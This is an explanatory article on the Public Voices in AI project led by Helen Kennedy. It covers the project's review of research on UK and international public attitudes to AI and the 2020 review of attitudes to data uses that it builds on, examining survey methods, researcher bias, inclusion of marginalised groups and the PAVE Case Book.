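# Helen Kennedy and the Public Voices in AI reviews of research on public attitudes to AI

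## The project and the 2020 review it built on

Helen Kennedy is Professor of Digital Society at the University of Sheffield and directs the Digital Good Network, a £4 million research network that studies how digital technologies can benefit people, society and the economy. According to her university profile, she has spent more than twenty years researching how people experience digital technology in everyday life, often with attention to inequalities of class, gender, race and disability. From April 2024 to March 2025 she led Public Voices in AI, a UK research project on what the public thinks and feels about artificial intelligence and how people could have more say in its development. The national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, gave the project £850,000, including up to £195,000 for participatory projects with groups that AI affects badly or that AI research tends to overlook,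 according to the university's announcement, *New UKRI project aims to ensure that public voices are front and centre*.

The Digital Good Network ran the project with four partners: the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society; the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI; the research company Elgon Social Research; and University College London. Kennedy led the project with support from Ros Williams, her associate director at the network. Susan Oman, a senior lecturer in data, AI and society at Sheffield, led the evidence review, working with Sara Cannizzaro, a postdoctoral researcher. The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes ran a national survey, and the Ada Lovelace Institute also worked with community researchers in Belfast, Southampton and the London borough of Lambeth. Other strands produced guidance for organisations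 that want to involve the public. Six members of the public sat on an advisory panel, which Connected by Data describes in *Public Voices in AI*. The team presented its results in Parliament on 26 March 2025, and Oman described the event in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*.

In 2020, Oman, Kennedy and three colleagues published a review of research on what people think about uses of their data. Much of the approach to AI in Oman's later review comes from it.

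### How an evidence review works

An evidence review collects and assesses existing research on a question instead of gathering new data. Decision-makers tend to favour systematic reviews. Oman (2025) described the usual procedure in *Assuring Inclusive AI*. Reviewers search databases for fixed keywords, check the results against quality criteria, discard the studies that fail and combine the main findings of the rest. The criteria often follow medical models, which favour randomised trials and representative samples. This procedure makes it harder for reviewers to pick the studies they like, but Oman objects that it also excludes small participatory studies in low-ranking journals, and therefore people whose voices are already marginal.

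Reviewers can widen the search by snowballing, which means following the references and sources of studies they have already found. This helps them find grey literature, the research that charities, governments, pollsters and companies publish outside academic journals, but the results depend on which studies they started with.

Some recent reviews of attitudes to AI are systematic and others are not. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, systematically reviewed 251 studies from 2011 to 2025 and asked what leads people to accept or resist AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* is a non-systematic review that combines surveys with participatory research and media analysis, mainly from North America and Europe. A review's question matters as much as its search method, because reviewers who ask what makes people accept AI will sort the same studies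 differently from those who ask what people want from it.

### What each kind of study can show

In an opinion survey, researchers ask many people the same questions. With a representative sample, they can estimate what share of a population holds a view, and they can compare groups if each group is large enough. For *Challenging assumptions about the relationship between awareness of and attitudes to data uses*, Taylor, Kennedy and Oman (2023) surveyed 2,000 UK adults in autumn 2020. They oversampled certain small groups, including ethnic minorities and claimants of the welfare benefit Universal Credit, which means they recruited more people from these groups than the groups' share of the population.

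Surveys are much weaker at showing how respondents understood a question. Taylor and colleagues borrowed some questions from the think tank Doteveryone, which had asked whether "organizations" collect data in various ways, and changed the wording to "any organizations". In Doteveryone's survey, 57% of respondents said that organisations collect data that people have shared collectively, compared with 83% in the new survey. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the extra word may explain the higher figures, although the two surveys also had different samples and ran at different times. Doteveryone had also counted it as false that organisations track people's eye movements online, which some of the Sheffield team doubted.

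Interviews and focus groups let people explain their views, but usually involve few participants. For *Complex ecologies of trust in data practices and data-driven systems*, Steedman, Kennedy and Jones (2020) held 11 focus groups with 68 people in two northern English cities about the BBC's use of its audiences' data. Surveys had repeatedly found that people want more control over their data, so the researchers described a personal data store, in which each user decides who may see what. Participants generally preferred it to current arrangements, but then considered the work involved. One called it "a great idea" and added that she would never use it. A survey question about control would have recorded her approval but not her unwillingness to use the system, though a sample of 68 people is too small to show how common that unwillingness is.

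In a deliberative study, members of the public learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views. This suits complicated subjects that most people have thought little about. It can show what a group concludes together but not what the wider public thinks now, and the conclusions depend partly on the teaching. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, examined the effect of such teaching in a one-day citizen jury they had run. Twelve jurors listed criteria for trusting data-driven systems, heard Kennedy present five benefits and five risks, and revised their list. They added six criteria, four of which related directly to the last risk she had raised, that people defer to such systems because the systems look objective. None of the six reached the jury's top five that morning, but a demand for human fail-safes was among its final five at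 the end of the day.

Other researchers test whether users accept a technology. Technology acceptance models typically predict whether people will use a system from how useful and easy to use they believe it is, and in user testing researchers observe people trying out a product. A hospital can use such research to judge whether its staff are likely to adopt a tool. The research usually doesn't ask whether the tool should be used at all, and it can easily miss people who will never operate the system but whose cases it will help to decide. In *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, Oman and Cannizzaro nonetheless included it, alongside social-science and participatory research, as evidence on public attitudes.

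### What the 2020 data review found

The earlier review came out of Living With Data, a project that Kennedy led with about £300,000 from the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. In *Living with data*, the foundation justified the work by saying that existing polls dealt with single issues and captured only snapshots of opinion. *Public understanding and perceptions of data practices*, by Kennedy, Oman and colleagues, covered research on the collection, analysis and sharing of data and on the outcomes of these processes. The team searched academic databases systematically and traced further studies from literature they already knew. The University of Sheffield reported at the time that they went through hundreds of references and focused on around 100 empirical studies from the previous five years.

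The academic studies were international, but the grey literature came only from the UK. The reviewers left out research on children, which they considered a specialist area, and research on health, because good reviews of it already existed. Health is one of the sectors that people trust most with their data, so leaving out this research may have made the public look slightly warier than it is across all uses.

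The findings on knowledge were mixed: some people understood some data practices, and the methods for measuring what they knew were not well developed. Concern was far more consistent and appeared across all the literature. But worried people often recognised benefits as well, and in some settings they felt in control, for instance with data from their own health trackers. In the later survey by Taylor and colleagues, 83% of respondents wanted more control over how organisations use their data, and 52% agreed that collecting and analysing data can be good for society.

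Emotions also shaped people's views. Kennedy, Oman and colleagues argue that feeling and reasoning inform each other, so it is a mistake to treat worry as a lack of knowledge that more information would fix. Taylor and colleagues' survey supports this argument. Among the respondents who answered the factual questions most accurately, 46% fell into the most critical group, compared with 36% of the whole sample. A single survey cannot establish whether knowledge made these people critical or whether critical people had read more, but either way the result gives little reason to expect public education to produce approval.

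Many people keep using services whose data practices they dislike. Kennedy, Oman and colleagues point to the idea of digital resignation, in which people put up with data collection because they feel unable to control it. They warn against reading continued use as apathy or acceptance, as some observers do. If this warning is right, usage figures are a poor measure of consent.

The reviewers also concluded that social inequalities play a major part in what people know about data practices, how much they worry and whom they trust, though they acknowledged that research had only begun to examine such differences. The evidence looks thinner for trust than for knowledge. In the BBC focus groups, older people, younger people with mild learning disabilities and people with experience of poverty tended to understand the broadcaster's practices less well than others. Steedman and colleagues looked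 for a similar pattern in trust and did not find one, though their groups were too small to rule it out.

### Trust and distrust together

The 2020 data review reports that people trust the police to handle their data but distrust criminal-justice decisions that software makes automatically. Kennedy, Oman and colleagues list this among the contradictory findings on trust, but it is reasonable to accept the police keeping a record of someone and still object to software deciding that person's case. The online experiment in *Artificial fairness* tested attitudes to automated decisions directly. Participants judged a policing decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm made it than when an officer did.

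Trust also varies a great deal with who holds the data. Steedman and colleagues cite a 2018 Open Data Institute survey in which 64% of UK respondents trusted healthcare providers with personal data, 10% trusted online retailers and 2% trusted marketing and advertising agencies. An overall figure for "trust in data use" would average out these differences.

The same person can both trust and distrust a single organisation. Polls had found that people trust institutions with data less than they trust those institutions in general, and the BBC focus groups suggest one reason. Some participants believed that the BBC meant to protect their data but doubted that it could, because they had heard of so many data breaches elsewhere. One said he subscribed to "the cock-up theory" rather than the conspiracy theory. Another participant distrusted the BBC with her data because of a news story about one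 of its presenters that had nothing to do with data. Someone who answers "no" to a survey question about trust might have either reason, and the two would need quite different remedies.

More trust is not always better. Steedman and colleagues cite the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data as a case where distrust was appropriate. The 2020 data review similarly argues that organisations have to earn trust, and it reports research suggesting that people would find them more trustworthy if they improved their communication, safeguards, accountability and transparency.

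### How researchers shape what they find

One of the ten findings by Kennedy, Oman and colleagues was that the questions, the methods, the interpretation, and the researchers' discipline and political orientation all affect the results of research. For example, most studies found that people were dissatisfied with how organisations use data, but the studies differed on what should change. Researchers who focus on systems concluded that technology providers should communicate more clearly and build in privacy protections from the start. Critical academics and some policy reports called for government legislation and enforcement. Data protection law already provided for some of these changes, so it was unclear whether people wanted new rules or wanted existing ones enforced.

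Kennedy's own work shows that changing the research method can also change the results. In a 2019 survey, she and her colleagues found that the standard arrangement, in which a company controls users' data under its terms of service, was by far the least popular of several ways to manage data. The citizen jury, held that summer, ranked it third of five. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones attributed the difference to deliberation, because the jurors had spent their time on the practical difficulties of the alternatives. That is plausible, although with twelve jurors some of the difference could be due to chance.

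The same scrutiny applies to the 2020 data review. Kennedy helped to establish critical data studies, a field concerned with the power that data gives some people over others, and she and her co-authors move quickly from finding that people are concerned to judging that "clearly, change is needed". Reviewers with a different outlook might have given more weight to the benefits that people also saw, but the concern itself would have been harder to explain away because it appeared in work from many disciplines and kinds of organisation.

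### The review's advice and its limits for AI

Kennedy, Oman and colleagues drew three main conclusions. Data issues are human issues, so decisions about data should start from the experience of the people affected. Context matters because attitudes depend on who gathers which data about whom, for what purpose and with what effects. Inequalities also matter because they influence people's knowledge, concern, trust and feelings.

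Their main advice to policy-makers was to look beyond headline findings and draw on evidence from different disciplines, policy areas and the charity sector. They also wanted data policy to connect with equalities policy, and asked governments and companies to do more to prevent harm instead of leaving it to individuals. They advised researchers to be open about their methods and avoid categorical claims. The Ada Lovelace Institute later took up the advice about headlines and reviewed nearly 40 studies of UK attitudes to data to help policy-makers use the wider evidence.

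The 2020 data review is limited as a source on AI because it covered AI and facial recognition only as "related phenomena", and its studies predate today's chatbots. By the fourth wave of the UK government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, six in ten people had used a chatbot in the previous three months. The older findings about particular technologies are therefore dated. The review's framework for reading studies, which covers survey questions, samples, recruitment, motives and funding, has aged less, and in the conference abstract *Public voices in AI* the project team proposed extending it to research on AI.

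## How the AI review was done and what it found about concern and benefit

In February 2025, near the end of the project, Oman and Cannizzaro presented slides on what they had found by applying a version of that framework to AI. Oman also explained the approach in an essay that month and later described the findings in her account of the launch in Parliament. All three are summaries that give the main conclusions and some examples but no tables of results, so they often don't show how many studies support a conclusion.

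### From search to classification

Oman objected that the quality filters in systematic reviews remove small participatory studies, and this objection shaped the method. The conference abstract *Public voices in AI* contains a related complaint, that such reviews give further authority to knowledge that already has it. Research on AI is also difficult to review because researchers disagree so much about methods and theories that Oman doubts their publications belong to one field. A reviewer who applied one discipline's standards would exclude much of the work from the others. Oman argued for appraising every kind of study that asks people about AI, including those that turn out to be weak.

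The team planned to search databases of academic, grey and practice-based literature, and then to use snowballing to reach the evidence behind the publications. Snowballing helps because a policy report may repeat a figure from a poll without the wording of the question, so a reviewer has to go back to the poll to judge the figure. To assess each study's methods, the team took the criteria from the 2020 data review and added others on equity and inclusion.

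Oman and Cannizzaro then asked two sets of questions about the evidence. The first covers who the researchers are, what they conclude and recommend, how and where they did the work, and why they did it, including who paid for it. The second covers who the public participants are and where they come from, what they said about which kind of AI, and how and why the researchers asked them. Because Oman and Cannizzaro recorded all of this, and not mainly what the public said, as many reviewers would, they could compare the people who do this research with the results they get.

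The slides give a total of around 350 pieces of evidence, but by the launch in March the figure was 320. Reviewers often discard duplicates and irrelevant items as they read, which may explain the drop, but neither source gives a reason. The summaries omit the search terms, the years covered and the number of studies in each category, so another team could not repeat the review from them. This is a drawback of the broad search, which keeps small studies from being excluded but leaves more to the reviewers' judgement. Outsiders can check a systematic review because it follows fixed rules.

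A People's Advisory Panel of six members of the public advised on the review and the rest of the project. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data, recruited them in June 2024 from people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI, choosing them for a spread of places and backgrounds. Connected by Data's project page, *Public voices in AI*, says the panel discussed the evidence review that October, in a meeting about which people developing and using AI need to hear from the public. The following February, the panel looked at the review's webtoons, which are comics for reading on a screen. Oman says the findings were shared in this form because of the panel's advice, and commissioned Kitty McKewan, a young working-class artist from Plymouth, to draw the webtoons.

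The panel had more influence on the rest of the project than on the evidence review. Connected by Data's *AI Funders Conference* (2026) says it influenced survey designs, decisions about grants and the presentation of findings. For the evidence review, the accounts describe advice on communication and audiences, but not on which studies to include or how to classify them. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), the panel members call themselves experts in their own lives, not in technology. But they had spent more time discussing AI than most people have, so they were better placed to judge whether the findings made sense to a lay reader than to represent the public.

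### Researchers' outlook and their results

The review's main result is that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find a positive public, while concerned critics tend to find a concerned one. According to Oman, this holds for AI in general, for particular technologies such as facial recognition, and for areas of use such as health. She concludes that researchers' motivations and methods affect the evidence they produce.

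If she is right, agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it appears. Ten studies that agree may share the same slant, whether they are by enthusiasts reporting public support or by critics reporting alarm. A policy-maker who reads only one group's work would see consistent results and have little reason to doubt them.

The slides call the two groups "opportunity advocates" and "concerned critics". At the launch, Gina Neff called them the builders and the blockers. Neff is a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London and deputy chief executive of Responsible AI UK, which funded the project. The word "blockers" is a little unfair to critics who want safeguards rather than a halt. Neff suggested looking for a productive way past the division. Oman answered that it should start with people being able to say that the evidence leaves them out or misrepresents them.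 This would give both groups a common test of their evidence, though it would not settle whether a given use of AI is a good idea.

### How reports play concern down

Oman and Cannizzaro found few studies that claim the public is unconcerned. More often, they argue, concern gets less prominence in reports than they had expected, and they list five ways this happens.

Some reports treat awareness of AI neutrally, without saying whether people are also worried. Others stress ambivalence. The slides quote a statement that Americans "remain split" between expecting mainly good effects from AI and expecting a mixture, which leaves out how many expect mainly bad ones. In other reports AI ranks below cybersecurity, online child sexual abuse and misinformation, but people can worry a great deal about AI and still want other problems dealt with first. Other researchers lead with approval, as in a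 report of "relatively high levels of support from the Australian public" for developing AI. Finally, some reports privilege the views of white, middle-class men, which plays down other people's discomfort.

Not all of this is distortion. GovAI also reports that many people hold mixed views, so a researcher who describes a divided public may be right. The charge of distortion is strongest when a study found substantial worry that a reader of its summary would miss. A single quoted sentence can't show this, because the worry may appear a few lines away.

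This happened with one of the slides' examples, a survey by Novozhilova, Mays and Katz of 1,150 people about their comfort with AI in different occupations. The slides quote the finding that men, and people who thought themselves more competent with technology, were more comfortable with AI. Oman accepts that this is correct but fears that a policy-maker would conclude that teaching people about technology will make them comfortable, and would never ask why some groups feel uncomfortable. That criticism of the sentence is fair, but Novozhilova and colleagues did not hide the discomfort. They report earlier in the same abstract that respondents in general were "not very comfortable" with AI management.

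### The survey of 15,000 people

The slides cite a 2022 survey of 15,000 people in Europe as an example of research that claims the public is unconcerned. The quotations come from *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022), which reported that "the majority of respondents were not concerned with AI at all". All 14,988 respondents were from the German population. The data came from 15 separate polls of about 1,000 people each between May 2020 and April 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT.

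To find out which AI issues people had in mind without prompting, Kieslich and colleagues asked respondents to name up to three that had recently concerned them most personally. Of the respondents, 51.4% said they had not been concerned with AI, 41.5% named at least one issue, 5.1% preferred not to answer and 2.0% did not know the term. Many of the answers were topics and not necessarily worries. Nearly a third of the people who named an issue mentioned self-driving cars or mobility, and others mentioned medicine or smart homes. "Not concerned" in this survey therefore means that a person had no AI topic on their mind, not that they felt relaxed about AI. Kieslich and colleagues caution that such people may still be aware of the issues.

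Their low figure for ethics needs similar care. The coders classed answers from only 943 people, about 6% of the whole sample, as ethical, and fairness, accountability and transparency came up least. They counted "autonomous driving" as an application even if the respondent was thinking of its dangers, and put job losses in a different category. An earlier survey in Germany, which Kieslich and colleagues cite, asked directly about particular ethical risks, and respondents saw unclear accountability and loss of control as major challenges. The two results are compatible if people seldom think about AI ethics unprompted but recognise the problems when someone describes them.

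The survey also fits poorly with the review's main result. Kieslich and colleagues want companies and governments to build AI ethically, believe this will happen only if citizens demand it, and regret that so few have the subject in mind. They share the concerned critics' outlook, yet their survey was the slides' example of an unconcerned public. They had expected to find little attention to ethics, so in a sense they too found what they were looking for. But if there were a simple link between outlook and findings, these critics would have reported public alarm rather than indifference.

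When the German survey is read correctly, little in the slides conflicts with the 2020 data review, which found concern across all the literature. The AI review's finding is that researchers report concern less prominently than expected, which doesn't show that the public became less worried between the two reviews. The AI review also covered health, which the earlier one left out, and product testing, where researchers may never ask about worry. The slides don't include how prominent Oman and Cannizzaro expected concern to be, so "less than expected" is hard to check.

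### Other explanations for the pattern

Researchers can probably influence the answers they get by choosing what to ask. Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for reasoning and decision-making, asked the same participants how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. 35% chose one of the two highest levels of concern for their own lives, compared with 55% for society. An enthusiast or a critic of AI could ask only the question that suited their view and still report the results truthfully.

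In *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed 44 papers containing public surveys on AI and examined their own pilot survey in six countries. They found that designers' Western values and assumptions enter the surveys. This supports the general idea that a designer's views affect a survey, but cultural assumptions are not the same as being for or against AI, and a survey with a strong Western slant can be biased either for or against it.

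Researchers' choice of which uses of AI to study could produce the same pattern, even if their questions were fair. The first wave of the Ada–Turing survey, run in the UK by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, covered attitudes to 17 uses of AI. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023), nine in ten people thought AI beneficial for detecting the risk of cancer, while 72% were concerned about advanced robotics such as driverless cars. Most people saw benefits in 11 of the uses, and more than half were concerned about six. Researchers who like AI may well be drawn to medicine, and critics to uses that people already dislike. Each group would then find that the public shared its outlook. Biały and colleagues, who compared studies by area of use, likewise found that attitudes vary with context as well as with the individual and the technology.

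Oman claims that the pattern appears within health and within facial recognition. If that holds up, it counts against this explanation, because the subject stays roughly the same. But "health" covers both software that helps a radiologist and software that decides who gets treatment, and people could reasonably welcome one and oppose the other. Studies of AI in general have the same problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), on the second wave of the survey, criticises research for typically treating AI as a single entity. When asked about "AI", one respondent may think of cancer scans and another of driverless cars, and the examples researchers give beforehand could sway their answers either way.

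Another difficulty is how the reviewers judged a researcher's outlook. If they relied on the tone and conclusions of the study, the result is partly circular, since a paper that reports an enthusiastic public will usually sound favourable to AI. A researcher's findings could also shape their outlook, since someone who interviews many worried people may become a critic. The summaries do not explain how Oman and Cannizzaro dealt with either possibility.

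A stronger test would have someone who had not seen the results classify the researchers, using evidence from outside each study, such as funding or earlier publications. Reviewers could then compare favourable and critical teams that studied the same use of AI with similar questions and samples. The summaries contain no such comparison, no count of studies by outlook and no effect size, so the link between outlook and findings is best treated as the informed judgement of two people who read some 320 pieces of evidence. The link is plausible, but the summaries do not show how strong it is or how much of it comes from biased methods.

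The summaries contain even less on what people think about benefit, trust and risk. Oman and Cannizzaro discuss benefit mostly as something that reports overemphasise, and they do not say which benefits people see or how often worried people see them too. They report no finding on whom the public trusts with AI. In her essay, Oman uses "trustworthy" to describe AI systems, and the risks she discusses are mainly legal risks to companies that ignore the people their systems affect. The summaries do not rank or count the dangers that members of the public fear.

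Later work from Sheffield has focused on who takes part in research on AI. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes the PAVE Case Book, a collection of case studies, as a direct response to the AI review. The case book covers more than 80 participatory and deliberative processes on AI from the previous five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. According to the university, the review's central argument was that the evidence on people's views doesn't adequately represent the people AI affects worst.

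## Which groups the evidence leaves out or misrepresents

Oman told the audience in Parliament that little of the evidence properly included diverse populations. Researchers may fail to recruit a group, ask questions that some of its members can't answer, not analyse its answers separately, or report them misleadingly. The summaries of the AI review describe these failures but don't count them, so it is unclear which is most common.

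### People whom surveys don't reach

The summaries don't list the missing groups either. Members of the project's advisory panel suggested some in an article published by Connected by Data. They wanted researchers to hear from older people, who may fear losing human contact when services adopt AI, and from South Asian communities, which may have different reasons to trust or distrust AI in healthcare. They also named the North of England, Northern Ireland and other places outside London and the South East. These are a small panel's suggestions, not measured gaps in the 320 pieces of evidence.

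Some people are missing from the evidence because they chose not to take part. A few panel members had decided not to own a smartphone, and the panel argued that people should be free not to take part in discussions of AI. But researchers usually can't tell whether someone who didn't answer a survey refused, never received an invitation or couldn't open it.

Oman asks whether people of different languages, ages and cultures can understand the questions, whether blind or deaf people can use them, and how anyone without internet access or a mobile phone would answer. A sample can match the population and still leave some of these people out. Taylor and colleagues recruited their online sample to match the UK population on gender, age, income and disability, and 27% of respondents reported a disability. But the survey was online, so it missed disabled people who can't complete a web survey.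 Respondents also had slightly higher qualifications than the population, partly because people who volunteer for web surveys tend to. The team removed anyone who typed unintelligible or irrelevant comments, which is a sensible check on paid respondents but could also exclude people who struggle with written English.

### Groups too small to analyse

Many researchers record their respondents' ethnicity or disability but report only the overall result. One reason is that surveys often include too few people from a small group to measure its views precisely. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In a survey of 1,000 people, a result of 50% has a margin of about 3 points. A group that makes up 4% of the population supplies about 40 of those respondents, and a 50% result among them has a margin of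 about 15 points. True support in the group could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, so the researchers can't say whether most of its members are for or against.

Researchers would need about 385 members of the group to bring its margin of error down to 5 points. If the group makes up 4% of the population, that means surveying more than 9,000 people. Oversampling is much cheaper, but it may still leave wide margins. Taylor and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people, of whom about 5% were white people from backgrounds other than White British. That is roughly 100 respondents, which gives a margin of about 10 points. The team warns that a difference of a few points from another group would not be statistically significant. The formula also covers only the error due to chance and does not account for people the survey could never have reached.

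Oman and Cannizzaro criticise researchers who boost a sample or collect demographic data without designing or analysing the study inclusively. That criticism is hard to answer when the researchers have recruited enough people. If only 40 respondents belong to a group, leaving out the group's result may be the honest choice, but the researchers can still release the data. Pooling ten comparable surveys that asked the same question would give about 400 respondents from the group and a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

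Broad categories can also hide smaller groups. Taylor and colleagues give a single set of figures for Asian respondents, so the panel can't use their results to answer its question about South Asian communities.

### Inclusion washing

Oman uses the term "inclusion washing" for research that targets a specific group to give the impression that the group accepts AI. Her main example is a finding that Black women support the use of AI in breast cancer diagnosis. According to Oman, the researchers approached only Black women and worded the questions so that they could easily make this claim. She contrasts it with other research suggesting that Black women suffer most from misdiagnosis and that health professionals often don't take them seriously. If the finding is unsound, it misrepresents these women and could lead decision-makers to fund a system they wrongly believe the women support.

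The example explains the idea well, but Oman does not name the study, and the slides mention only the general practice. Readers therefore can't check how many women took part, what the questions were or how far the researchers generalised from the answers.

Researchers who want to understand how Black women experience diagnosis have good reason to recruit only Black women, and Oman herself defends small studies with marginalised groups. The faults she describes are the leading questions and the claim based on them. "Washing" also implies a motive, which is difficult to establish from a published paper.

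*Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) describes its sample in more detail, so readers can see who is missing. The researchers offered a 29-question survey to every patient who came for breast screening at one US institution between February and August 2023. They recorded race, ethnicity, education and income, and tested which factors predicted acceptance of AI. Of the 518 who took part, about half were non-Hispanic white and two-thirds had at least a college degree. The sample was well educated, and women who don't attend screening had no chance to answer.

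The survey by Taylor and colleagues shows how wording could create a false impression of acceptance. They used a statistical method to sort respondents into four groups by their patterns of answers. One group, which they called Agree, endorsed nearly every statement about data, whether favourable or critical. According to their table, it included 31% of Black respondents and 15% of White British respondents. If the survey had contained only favourable statements, these people would have looked like supporters. Taylor and colleagues suggest that they may have been resigned to data uses, found the statements hard to interpret or ticked the same box to finish quickly.

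Misreporting can also be accidental, and this article seems to contain two cases. The text describes Black respondents as more likely to be Neutral, but the table puts 11% of them in that group, slightly below the 13% for the whole sample. The discussion describes older people as more likely to be Disbelievers, who tended to call true statements false, but in the table 26% of people aged 18 to 24 were Disbelievers, compared with 9% of those aged 65 or over. A policy-maker who read only the discussion would be misled about both age groups.

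### Why some people are less comfortable with AI

The survey by Novozhilova and colleagues found that men and people who felt competent with technology were more comfortable with AI. Oman worried that policy-makers would respond with lessons instead of asking why other people are uneasy. The survey can't show that lessons would change anyone's mind, because respondents received no teaching and answered only once. They also rated their own competence, and someone can feel confident without being skilled.

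Gender and income predicted comfort even in statistical models that included perceived competence. So if a course made everyone feel equally competent, women and people on lower incomes would probably still be less comfortable on average. Oman suspects that social inequality explains such differences. This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because the researchers asked people how comfortable they were, not why.

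The slides make the finding look broader than it was by ending their quotation at "more comfortable with AI", when the original sentence continues "management in every domain". Respondents were judging AI agents that would manage work such as surgery, supermarkets and hiring, and act on their own decisions. A person could dislike this and still welcome AI as an assistant.

Some researchers draw the inference that Oman fears. *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, a UK survey, found that comfort with technology was the strongest predictor of accepting AI, and suggested that digital literacy programmes might indirectly make people more receptive. Half of the participants accepted AI-assisted breast imaging and 44.5% accepted AI-assisted triage, with a strong emphasis on oversight by clinicians. Better oversight might matter more than digital literacy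 training to those who refused.

Taylor and colleagues found that people who knew more about data uses criticised them more strongly, but people who knew little were almost as likely to have doubts. Only 20% of the Disbelievers were in the most negative group, the Critical. Many other people were Cautious, meaning they held similar opinions less strongly. The Critical and Cautious together made up about 77% of the Aware, who were the most accurate respondents, and 75% of the people who mostly answered "don't know".

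The results for men and women give Oman's argument better support. Men were more often Aware than women (28% to 23%) but less often Critical (33% to 39%). Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for why women were more often Critical, because the Aware were more critical than other people.

These studies provide limited evidence about AI. Taylor and colleagues quizzed people on data uses, whereas Novozhilova and colleagues asked how competent people felt with technology, and the same person could score well on both. Taylor and colleagues also gave respondents the correct quiz answers before asking about their attitudes, which may have influenced their responses.

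Research on breast screening suggests the opposite. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, a study of screening clients in Victoria, Australia, cites surveys in which women with more education and knowledge of AI were more supportive of it. It also cites one in which women over 50 supported AI more than younger women did, despite being less familiar with it. The findings may differ because learning that software can help a doctor find cancer is unlike learning how companies profit from personal data, which 60% of Taylor and colleagues' respondents opposed. Their survey therefore doesn't establish that learning about AI makes people critical.

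### What Oman asks of evidence and of AI companies

Oman ended her speech in Parliament with six marks of good evidence. In her view, good evidence is good at:

- including people who are often overlooked
- being sensitive to the needs of diverse groups
- taking account of differences in the analysis
- reporting on inequalities in the findings
- communicating diverse perspectives clearly in the recommendations
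- reflecting on how it serves the communities that took part.

These cover a study from recruitment to its final report, so a reviewer could use them to find where a group dropped out. They are not a complete test of quality, because none of them covers sample size or neutral questions, and Oman says separately that evidence also needs rigorous social science methods. She sets no thresholds, so two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a study passes.

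Oman also wants to change AI assurance, the methods organisations use to measure whether their systems are trustworthy and to demonstrate this to governments, regulators and customers. In her essay, she proposes that all voices, especially those of the people most affected, should appear in evidence that developers and policy-makers can readily use. She also argues that researchers should take special care that voices are not missing or misrepresented, and that assurance should require developers, deployers and decision-makers to have an AI literacy that includes the perspectives of diverse publics.

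The last proposal reverses the usual argument about training by requiring the people who build and buy AI to learn about the public. Oman cites early results from the project's survey of AI researchers, in which most experts wanted AI to reflect human values but did not consult social science research on what those values are. She thinks legal duties would be more effective than moral appeals. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI and consider the people on whom they will use it. But considering people is a weaker duty than asking them, and a company could meet it with poor research. Someone would also have to judge the evidence under these proposals, and Oman doesn't say who.

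### Whether weak studies make a review less reliable

One objection to reviewing every study that asks people about AI is that studies with bad samples or leading questions produce wrong answers, and adding more of them doesn't make the answers right. Systematic reviewers exclude weak studies for this reason. A review that includes every study could also give a dozen interviews the same weight as a national survey.

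Oman's objection to quality filters is also about reliability, because excluding studies introduces its own bias. Each remaining study may be sound, but the review may still miss the people who took part in the small participatory studies that were excluded.

Much of this disagreement goes away if reviewers separate including a study from trusting its conclusions. The *Public voices in AI* team planned to do that, and Oman agrees that much of the research isn't good enough to guide decisions. A small study can reveal a reason for distrust that no survey designer had thought of, even though it can't show how many people share it. Including weak studies also has a practical benefit, because a strict filter might have discarded the breast cancer study that Oman criticises, and then nobody would have warned policy-makers about it. But the summaries don't report how the team graded the studies,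 so readers can't tell how much the weak ones affected the conclusions.

### The PAVE Case Book

The PAVE (Public AI Voices and Engagement) Case Book gathers research that decision-makers might otherwise miss. Tim Davies of Connected by Data proposed it after the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He guessed that direct testimony from people affected by AI made up less than 1% of what delegates encountered there. In *Expanding the Visibility of Public Voice on AI*, Davies (2026) argued that there was no shortage of public insight, but that people could too easily ignore it. Oman, by contrast, sees the problem as evidence that leaves people out. Both can be true, since a participatory project may include a neglected group but never reach a policy-maker.

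The University of Sheffield counts over 280 organisations that took part in these processes. The collection shows that people in many countries can contribute to decisions about AI, and organisers can borrow its methods. But the totals of 200,000 participants and 95 countries are weak evidence of representation. The 80 or so processes averaged about 2,500 participants, but a few large surveys could account for most of the total, while a citizens' assembly adds only a few dozen people. A country counts towards the 95 whether its participants were poor farmers or university students in the capital.

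Davies (2026), in *Citizens' Track on AI Update*, invited people who had commissioned, run or researched such processes to nominate them, and asked for "inspiring and good practice examples". Entries had to arrive by 5 June to be considered for a showcase in July. Organisers with time, contacts and a success to report were the most likely to respond, so reviewers can't tell from the Case Book how often participation fails or which groups it usually misses. They would need to know whom each project invited, who came and who dropped out, including in projects that went badly. Connected by Data (2026) reported at the end of July that a multilingual standard for describing the processes was still being planned.

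The Case Book also supplies evidence for a campaign. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies describes a white paper he wrote with Octavia Field Reid, Oman and Rich Wilson, which calls for permanent public participation in international decisions about AI. Community assemblies would deliberate locally, and officials could consider their conclusions at set "docking points" in bodies such as the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The partners hope that hundreds of assemblies will contribute to the next Global Dialogue, but at the end of July the plan had no dedicated budget. If organisers can't pay for interpreters or recruit people who are offline, the assemblies could miss many of the same people the surveys miss.

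## What surveys, community research and other reviews show

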